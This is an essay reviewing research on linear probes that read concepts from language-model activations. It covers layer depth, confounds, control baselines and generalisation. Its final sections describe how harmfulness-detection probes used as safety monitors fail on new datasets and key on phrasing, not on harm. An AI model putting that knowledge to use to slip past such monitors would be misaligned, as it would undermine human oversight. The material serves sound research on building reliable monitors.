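Probes almost perfectly read properties defined by particular words, such as "contains the phrase 'credit card'". Ambition seems much more abstract, since a text can express it without using the word. In the data that Abdelwahab and colleagues generated, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambitious and "I need the followers to see this" does not. Their last-token probes for Llama-3-8B classified such passages with 81% accuracy at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

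Most of this signal is in the words themselves. A linear probe on the average of a passage's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 87%. Ambition is an abstract idea, but in short passages words such as "aim" probably identify it. The gap between a word-level baseline and a probe on later layers is therefore a better guide to how abstract a concept is, in the sense of not being tied to particular words, than the concept's name. By that measure, many AxBench concepts are concrete, because their descriptions tend to be about single tokens.

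### High in a hierarchy of categories

"Is an animal" is more abstract than "is a poodle" in another sense, because it covers more kinds of thing with less in common. Park and colleagues studied such hierarchies in 2025, using the output vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. According to the summary in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), models encode the hierarchy as orthogonality. For example, the vector for "bird" might be the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. A probe along the "animal" direction would then give birds, fish and dogs the same score, so the broad category would be easy to read.

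Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers and included names longer than one token. Their data contained chains such as "Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia", and they kept only the links the model got right in a multiple-choice test. For each level, they fitted an inverted map like the one Chanin and colleagues used, which turns the model's activation for a parent category into a direction for its members. They fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. The table gives the share of test items that each method assigned to the right parent in Llama-3.1-8B.

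| Method | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Average activation | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

A support vector machine can't predict parents missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues trained it on some of the test items. It still scored lower than the inverted map. All of these figures probably understate how well separate yes-or-no probes could do, because here the right parent has to outscore every other candidate.

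The table averages over all levels, so it doesn't show whether broad categories are harder to read than narrow ones. The inverted map made errors with both. For example, it placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but got Eastern Asia and Asia right, and it correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans but then chose fish over mammals. Accuracy differed greatly by subject matter, at 0.93 for organisations and 0.52 for research topics.

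### Moral concepts and writing quality

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes for six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty, in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each theme, matching each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. It also wrote 300 dilemmas between two themes, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Probes for the 15 kinds of dilemma averaged 94.2% accuracy.

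Each theme had only eight test pairs, so a single error changes the accuracy by about six points. The negative examples were neutral, so a probe for fairness could succeed partly by detecting moral content of any kind. The six directions do overlap, with an average cosine of 0.26 (0 means at right angles and 1 means identical), compared with 0.01 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

"Raises a question of fairness" is also closer to a topic than to a judgement. In the 113-dataset study, a probe for "is morally acceptable", which is a judgement, scored between 0.83 and 0.89.

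*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on another kind of judgement, the quality of student essays. The essays answered eight writing tasks, and a probe trained on seven of them predicted human scores on the eighth. For Qwen3-8B, agreement with the human scores averaged 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier essay-scoring system the paper lists.

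Overall quality, the most abstract judgement, was easier to read than conventions such as spelling and punctuation, with agreement of 0.71 against 0.54. Inconsistent marking may partly explain the gap. When Chi and colleagues left one task's essays out of the training data for Llama-2-7B, agreement on conventions in another task rose by 23%.

These results don't directly show what fraction of predicates can be read linearly. The probes predicted graded scores, read the output of a single attention head instead of the residual stream, and were applied after the model had been prompted to evaluate the essay.

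### Properties that need inference

Some properties depend on several parts of a text together, or on facts the text leaves out. In the 113-dataset study, the probe for whether one sentence neither implies nor contradicts another did about as well as the probe for moral acceptability.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, tested linear probes on a puzzle that needs more reasoning. It states that a coin is heads up, lists several people who each flip it or don't, and asks whether it is still heads up. The answer is yes when the number of flips is even, so this is a parity predicate, which no cutoff on a weighted count of the flips can capture. A linear probe scored 0.53 at the first layer of LLaMA-7B and 0.98 halfway through the model, so the layers in between had apparently combined the flips into a form that a linear probe can read. The result might not hold for a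 story about coins that never asks whether the coin is still heads up.

Jin and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions that require unstated facts, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a war that lasted from 1945 to 1946. A probe for the right answer scored 0.84 halfway through LLaMA-13B's layers.

### Why depth should matter

The first layer's attention block can already collect information about which words came earlier, but working out what they mean together usually takes more steps. To tell that "not" applies to "good", or whether the number of flips is even, later layers have to combine the results of earlier ones. Word-level properties should therefore become readable at earlier layers than properties that depend on how words combine.

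The last layers produce the scores for the next token. Training rewards only that prediction, so a property of the preceding text may become harder to read in these layers if it no longer affects the next word. Each block adds to the residual stream, so the information may remain, but the additions can make a small difference between positive and negative examples hard to detect.

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which lower layers capture words and surface features, middle layers grammar, and upper layers meaning. However, when *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a standard collection of text-embedding tasks, some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often near the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a similar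 pattern in multilingual models, where correlations across languages grew until about three quarters of the way through and then declined, so the first and last layers may depend more on the particular language of the text.

### Nine properties at six depths

Jin and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer of nine models, all now old. The table gives the AUROC at six depths of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers. The last column gives the average accuracy of three somewhat newer models when asked directly for the answer.

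| Property | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City is in the country named | 0.444 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 92% |
| Full film review is positive | 0.811 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 94% |
| Sentence from a film review is positive | 0.737 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 91% |
| Headline is sarcastic | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.932 | 66% |
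| Coin is still heads up | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.818 | 0.602 | 59% |
| Factual statement is true | 0.506 | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.808 | 71% |
| Tweet is hate speech | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 76% |
| Answer to a question is yes | 0.565 | 0.653 | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.666 | 70% |
| Statement is true common knowledge | 0.609 | 0.687 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 65% |
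| Properties at 0.90 or above | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | |

As expected, readability for the coin puzzle and the yes-or-no questions peaks two thirds of the way through the layers and then falls steeply. Sentiment is readable after a quarter of the layers and stays readable to the end. Hate speech is already highly readable in the early layers and becomes only slightly more so in later ones.

Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, and they call the layer at which a concept is acquired its "concept depth". The argument is partly circular, because they classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it in the early or middle layers. They also classed common knowledge as easy because probe accuracy on it levels off early. But it levels off at about 75%, and always guessing the more common label would be right about 74% of the time in the Gemma-7B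 data.

In other studies, probe performance rises with depth and then stays flat. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to estimate the locations of places and the dates of people and events from the activations for their names. The estimates improved through roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off. In more recent models, Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way through before running their tests. In every model, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best score among ten depths.

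In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) more directly tested the prediction that abstract concepts take shape over a wider range of layers than concrete ones. At each layer, Henry measured the distance between the average activations of positive and negative texts, relative to the scatter within each group. In a follow-up with 17 concepts in 45 models, the width of this range had a correlation of 0.31 with the concepts' abstraction, but the ranking of abstraction was Henry's own.

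Henry also expected concepts to appear in a similar order in different models. For seven concepts in 29 models, the median rank correlation with the average order was only 0.05, but it rose to 0.43 with another rule for choosing each concept's main layer. So there is some evidence that abstract concepts form differently, but that evidence depends heavily on the method.

### Abstraction, labels or the model?

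Comparing models on the same texts and labels can show whether a low score comes from the model. The probe for the coin puzzle scored 0.98 halfway through LLaMA-7B but only about 0.70 in the middle of the smaller Gemma-2B. The property is equally abstract for both models, so the gap must come from what each model computes.

Properties that language models have trouble judging when asked directly also tend to be hard for probes. Across the nine properties in the table, the rank correlation between the models' accuracy when asked directly and Gemma-7B's best probe score is 0.65. Sarcasm is an exception, with 66% accuracy when asked directly and a probe score of 0.97. The sarcastic headlines come from The Onion, a satirical website, and the others from HuffPost, so the probe may mostly be recognising each outlet's style.

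If a property requires inference, its score should rise as the layers carry out that inference, as in the coin puzzle. Disputed labels would instead produce a flat curve. The score for common knowledge rises by only 0.06 after the first quarter of the layers and never exceeds 0.75. Models asked directly agree with the labels only 65% of the time. Two people labelled each statement as true common knowledge, false common knowledge or neither, and reasonable people could disagree about many of the statements. But a flat curve can also mean that the model never computes the property, so only checking a sample of the labels by hand can distinguish the two explanations.

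Abdelwahab and colleagues also say that some of their labels were quite subjective, and they don't know how many errors this caused. None of these studies compares concrete and abstract properties while holding the reliability of the labels and the model's ability fixed, so a low score for an abstract property is weak evidence that abstraction is the cause.

### The theory covers only the last layer

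The best theoretical reasons for expecting linear directions apply only at the end of the model. A model scores each possible next token y by the dot product of the final activation h, after a normalisation step, with that token's output vector u_y. It then converts the scores into probabilities, so for any two tokens y and y′,

log(P(y)/P(y′)) = h·(u_y − u_y′).

The right-hand side is a linear probe's score, with the direction u_y − u_y′, so any property that determines whether "he" or "she" is more likely to come next can be read linearly from the normalised final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch based their account of linear representations on this relationship. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) added an argument that gradient descent favours a common direction for each concept. Neither argument extends to the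 middle layers, because nonlinear blocks separate those layers from the output. Park and colleagues' work on hierarchies has the same limit because it examined only the output vectors and single-token concepts, as Sakata and colleagues point out.

Even at the last layer, the formula does not cover properties that leave the next token's probabilities unchanged. For example, by the end of a long text, whether it mentioned a lawsuit may be irrelevant to the next word.

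The coin puzzle result shows that the theory is incomplete. The prompt ends by asking for "Yes or No", so if Gemma-7B had consistently favoured the correct answer, the probe would have read it easily from the last layer. Instead, the probe's score fell from 0.92 at two thirds of the model's depth to 0.60 at the last layer. The model seems to have computed much of the answer in its middle layers without using it to predict the next word.

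### One layer for all, or the best layer for each?

When all nine properties are read at the same depth of Gemma-7B, the share that reaches a threshold of 0.90 ranges from 0% at the first layer to 67% at two thirds of the depth. Reading each property at its own best depth raises the share to 78% (seven of nine). The additional property is hate speech, which reaches the threshold only at the last layer, with a score of 0.901. With about 1,200 test texts, the standard error is around 0.01, so hate speech could easily have missed the threshold.

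Choosing the layer with the highest test score makes these chance passes more common. In the earlier example, about 30% of predicates with a true AUROC of 0.88 passed a threshold of 0.90 by chance. With four such layers and independent errors, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and are tested on the same texts, so their errors are far from independent, but trying every layer of a large model still inflates the fraction of predicates that pass.

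In the essay study, Chi and colleagues chose among 1,024 probes, one for each attention head in Llama-2-7B, and reported the one that did best on the test essays. They acknowledge that, because they used the test essays to choose the probe, their higher scores don't show that the method beats earlier systems.

To avoid the problem, a researcher can choose the layer on separate validation texts. When a predicate has too few texts for that, it is safer to fix one layer in advance for all predicates, as Sadeghi and Becker did. A fixed layer worked almost as well for their concepts, but in Gemma-7B a fixed layer near the end would have missed the coin puzzle. Researchers should therefore state which rule they used when they report coverage, since the fraction of predicates that can be read at layer 20 is a different quantity from the fraction that can be read at each predicate's best layer.

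### How a direction builds up

A property can remain readable through many layers while its direction changes. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calculated a difference-of-means direction at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models, then compared the directions at the start and end of the range of layers around each concept's main peak in separation. Their average cosine was 0.285, whereas repeated estimates of the same direction agreed at about 0.97.

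The direction can change this much even though each block only adds to the residual stream. Suppose the positive and negative texts differ by (1, 0) at an early layer, and later blocks add (0, 3) to that difference. The total difference is then (1, 3), whose cosine with the original direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The early direction may still separate the texts at the later layer if other variation along it has not grown too much, but in general a researcher has to fit a new probe at each layer.

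In Henry's tests, directions worked better when read from a later layer. Directions read just after the range of layers in which they turn did better than those read at the peak in 69% of 493 cases. This first suggested that a direction works best once it has stopped turning, but the same directions did better than those from other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

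Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which parts of a model produce the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. The remaining paths from the transcoders' sparse features to the probe are linear, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to the score.

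In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the next token lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without ever changing the predicted token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 102. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

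Palit and colleagues also located the layer where each probe's score rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 of 26 for toxicity, layer 14 for truthfulness, and one of the later layers for sentiment. But when Jin and colleagues tested the older Gemma-2B, a probe for sentiment in film reviews scored 0.94 only a quarter of the way through the model. The steepest rise therefore may not be where a property becomes readable. Activation vectors tend to grow longer in later layers, which can raise the scores of positive texts without separating them better from negative ones.

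## When a probe succeeds, what has it shown?

A high score on unseen texts shows that a probe can predict the labels. The probe may track the named property, something that usually accompanies it, or just the words in the text, and the model may not use that information. Fewer probes pass when researchers test for these possibilities. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, could decode nearly every arithmetic concept they had enough data for. Of the 1,330 cases they examined further, only 46 met all four of their criteria.

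### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

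| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to define coverage with linear probes, although even the linear probe memorised a great deal.

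Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table would solve the control task by returning the tag each word had in the training data. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify a word from its activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this objection with the finding that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, which would not happen if accuracy depended on the probe alone.

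Control tasks are also hard to apply to predicates of whole texts. Hewitt and Liang's method works because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, but whole texts rarely recur. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe reached 32% accuracy and an attention probe 88%. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the paper takes this as evidence that the successful probe was reading information rather than computing it. But a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions however powerful it was, so this control can't distinguish reading from computing. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would give a random label to each author or website and test the probe on new texts from the same ones.

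### Models with random weights

Researchers can also fit the same probe to a model that has learned nothing about context, as Hewitt and Liang did by passing ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the network's output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. Most words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so a probe can usually predict it from the word alone. Selectivity was lower for the untrained network, at 20.6 compared with 26.0 and 31.4, which suggests that probes on the trained layers relied less on recognising individual words.

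*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested.

For the new test, the researchers fitted sentiment probes to BERT and to 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. At the usual 5% level, a layer fails this test if at least five of the 100 copies do as well as it does. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The sentiment test used just 1,000 sentences, and BERT is an old, small model, so a larger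 experiment might find a difference.

A third test tried to read the locations of places from Pythia-160M, a small model. A linear readout of the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

Sentiment and location are still readable. Random layers can preserve information about which words a text contains, so a probe on a random model works much like the word-count baseline. Comparing the trained model with a random one measures what training on context added, and coverage would be lower if only those gains counted. Training can also account for the whole result, as in the XOR experiments, where the probe could read nothing after the weights were shuffled.

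### Two scores with the same AUROC

Even when a trained model adds a lot, the probe may be reading a mixture of properties. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why AUROC can fail to reveal this. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Whether the review praises the food is a nuisance attribute, a different property that correlates with the first in the data. Let T be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for food.

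| Service | Food | Pure score, T | Mixed score, T + 0.7N |
|---|---|---|---|
| praised | praised | 1 | 1.7 |
| praised | criticised | 1 | 1.0 |
| criticised | praised | 0 | 0.7 |
| criticised | criticised | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1. But if someone rewrites just the sentence about food, only the mixed score changes.

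Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the mixed score look better than the pure one. If both scores also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the AUROC depends on how often the two opinions agree.

| Reviews in which the two opinions agree | Pure score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| none | 0.88 | 0.64 |

When a restaurant review's opinions of the food and the service usually agree, the food opinion helps predict the service opinion. A researcher who tested many service probes on such reviews and kept the one with the highest AUROC would keep a probe that reads both opinions.

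### Editing only the food

Klein tested four pairs of properties in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, fitting 70 ordinary linear probes for each pair and model. The nuisance attribute matched the target in 90% of the training texts. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.998 on new texts with the same correlation.

Klein then measured how far each probe's score moved when an edit changed only the nuisance attribute. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first names in a biography. The table gives the average shift as a fraction of the gap between the two classes. A shift of 1 would mean the edit moved the score as much as a change in the target property. Each range covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

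| Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | writer refers to themselves | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | contains a negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some of Qwen's restaurant probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

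Klein used two language models as judges to remove bad edits, and only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits passed both. The filtering probably did not create the effect, because the full set of edits also moved scores. For all of Qwen's probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, the full set moved scores by 0.61 to 1.15, and the accepted edits moved them by 0.46 to 0.89.

Klein also ran a test using only texts in which the target and the nuisance disagreed. On these texts, Qwen's near-best restaurant probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69. For each of the other three pairs, some of Qwen's near-best probes stayed above 0.90 and others fell below it. At a threshold of 0.90, coverage of these four properties would be 100% on texts like the training data but anywhere from 0% to 75% on the conflicting texts, depending on which near-best probe the researcher happened to pick for each property. The test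 is deliberately harsh, and Klein warns against treating it as a measure of what a probe detects, because a probe that responded only to bad food would get a perfect score.

### How the training texts shape the direction

Most of the systematic effect disappeared when Klein trained the probes on texts in which the nuisance agreed with the target only half the time. The average shift was then within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurants in Qwen.

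The restaurant probes still responded to food in individual reviews. Edits typically moved their scores by 0.25, up or down, but these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. This may be partly because the service and food directions overlap, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, so a change along one also moves the activation along the other.

The nuisance can be unrelated to the target outside the training set. Reviewers refer to themselves in 66% of negative product reviews and 68% of positive ones, while negation is more common in negative reviews. Yet probes trained on texts with an artificial correlation picked up self-reference more strongly than negation. Any accidental difference between the positive and negative examples in a concept dataset could have the same effect. This is a particular concern when the two groups come from different sources, such as the bills and customer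 reviews in Agarwal's benchmark.

A higher AUROC did not reliably mean that a probe was less affected by the nuisance. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and the size of the shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the pair and the model. Removing the nuisance directions before fitting the probe, and then choosing the probe that did best on conflicting texts, worked better. This reduced the shift by 0.04 to 0.34 in every setting and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. For restaurants in Qwen, the shift fell from 0.69 to 0.34. But researchers can do this only for a nuisance they have thought of and labelled.

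### Four criteria in arithmetic

In arithmetic, a researcher can list in advance the quantities that a probe might confuse. Kumar and colleagues studied 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the last digit of an answer or the amount carried. They read the activation at the final equals sign in five layers each of GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, which gave 1,620 combinations of concept, model and layer. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly.

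A case counts as decodable if the average activation changes with the concept's value by more than would be expected by chance. The researchers tested this by shuffling the values 1,000 times and comparing the real differences between the averages with the shuffled ones. Of the 1,620 cases, 1,445 (89%) passed, 20 failed, and 155 had too little data to test. The test is easy to pass because, with thousands of problems, even a small difference between averages can be larger than chance would produce. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how many cases reach an AUROC of 0.90, or any other score.

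The shape criterion concerns how the activations are arranged as the value changes. Kumar and colleagues fitted six shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, and compared each with a smooth curve that doesn't repeat. They scored each shape on how well it accounted for the activations, with a penalty for flexibility. In all 338 cases where one shape clearly scored best, that shape was either a torus or a "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with the value.

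Ownership concerns whether the shape belongs to the concept or comes from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the product of the operands' last digits. The researchers removed the directions of all related concepts on their list and fitted the shape again. They called the shape owned if its advantage over the smooth curve grew, and inherited otherwise. The last digit of a product had an inherited shape in all 30 of its cases. The sum of the two tens digits had an owned shape in one layer of GPT-J, where its advantage nearly doubled after the removal.

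The criterion of causal use requires changing the activations. Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the shape's directions with its average over many problems. They counted the shape as used if this changed the model's score for the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the same replacement along random directions did. If the other answers' scores stay the same, a change of 0.5 alters the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.6.

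| Requirement | Cases that meet it, out of 1,330 |
|---|---|
| Decodable | 1,330 |
| Strongest grade of evidence for the shape | 419 (32%) |
| Shape owned | 253 (19%) |
| Shape used | about 555 (42%) |
| All four | 46 (3%) |

The 1,330 cases are not a subset of the 1,620. Kumar and colleagues pooled results from the original activations and two altered versions, but they judged ownership only for concepts that had a list of related concepts. The 46 successes come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. If the last three criteria were independent, about 33 cases would meet all of them, so the total is low mostly because three modest pass rates are multiplied together.

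Kumar and colleagues call the count of 46 conservative because a case must pass a threshold at every stage. The ownership rule is especially strict. A shape counts as inherited if its advantage falls slightly after the removal, even if the evidence for it is still overwhelming, and the removal can delete directions that belong to the concept itself. The count could also be too high, since a shape may look owned only because the researchers left a related concept off the list.

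A probe for one concept can be reliable even when it relies on directions that belong to another. In multiplication, the product of the factors' last digits always determines the last digit of the answer, so a probe that reads that product will be right about the last digit in every problem. But a probe that judges a restaurant's service by reading food quality can be wrong, because a restaurant can have good food and bad service. For measuring coverage, whether two concepts share directions matters less than whether one can vary without the other in the texts.

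### Does the model use what the probe reads?

In the arithmetic study, models often depended on the directions the probes found. Across the 1,330 cases, removing all of a probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The effect varied greatly with depth. For the main addition concepts in GPT-J, the drop averaged 53 points in the middle layer but only 2 points at layer 4, although probes could decode nearly all the main concepts at every layer tested. Owned shapes were about as likely to affect the answer as inherited ones (41% and 42%).

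Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detected truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how much changing the feature slightly affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

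Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 27%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Removing shared features changed 12% of answers, and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5%. So the probe was reading some features that the model relied on, but its weights alone didn't show which ones.

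An intervention that fails to change a model's answer is weaker evidence than one that changes it. *Dead Salmons* describes earlier work in which removing an important component had no effect because other parts of the network compensated. A direction that seems unused may therefore be one of several routes to the same answer.

### What a monitor needs

Many users of probes can reply that none of this matters to them. A company that wants to find complaints among millions of messages needs accurate predictions, and a thermometer is useful even though it has no effect on the weather. Coverage also depends only on how well probes predict.

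This reply is sound about causal use, but it doesn't solve the problem of mixed scores. Suppose a restaurant chain uses a probe to monitor opinions of its service, and then hires better cooks. If the probe partly measures opinions of the food, its service score will rise even if opinions of the service stay the same. The score was reliable only while opinions of the food and the service moved together, so a monitor has to be reliable on the texts it will be used on after such correlations change.

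### New kinds of text

A probe can be accurate on new examples from the datasets it was trained on and still fail on other datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, they flagged between 0% and 31% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench.

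A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, but not all. When the harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless requests from a new source than of harmful requests from HarmBench. Moving the threshold can't fix these probes, because they score so many harmless requests above harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in those datasets are usually worded, much as the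 restaurant probes learned about food.

A training set in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words helps show whether a probe detects more than those words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which has 450 such prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" It tested each probe on kinds of prompt missing from the probe's training data. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they must have used information beyond the obvious words.

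On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were labelled safe. Some of those labels may be wrong, because they came from the benchmark's moderation process. Tsatsos nevertheless concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

The same probes performed about as well when the model changed. Tsatsos fitted them to four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions that the developers had trained further to chat or reason. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. The old direction can still separate the two groups after such a turn, as it can when directions turn between layers.

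Some probes also work on new texts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has linked the wrong details to the people or things in its prompt. The test prompts had unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar distracting text or a different amount of competing information. In all six models and for each of these changes, a probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, without being refitted. These were controlled changes to a single kind of task, so they were probably easier to handle than a new source of text.

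When a probe fails on new texts, the property may still be linearly readable there along a different direction. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers on the task they were trained on, but the separation mostly disappeared on other tasks, especially for long answers. Yet linear probes trained and tested on each task separately still did well.

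A predicate such as "the answer is correct" can count as linearly readable by a looser or a stricter standard. Under the looser one, a researcher may fit a new probe for each source of text, and the predicate is readable in every source where such a probe passes. The stricter standard requires one direction to work across all sources, so a predicate that meets the looser standard can still fail. Most published scores measure the looser standard, because their training and test texts come from the same source. To measure the stricter one, a researcher could collect positive and negative examples of each predicate from several sources, fit the probe on all but one source, and test it on the one left out.
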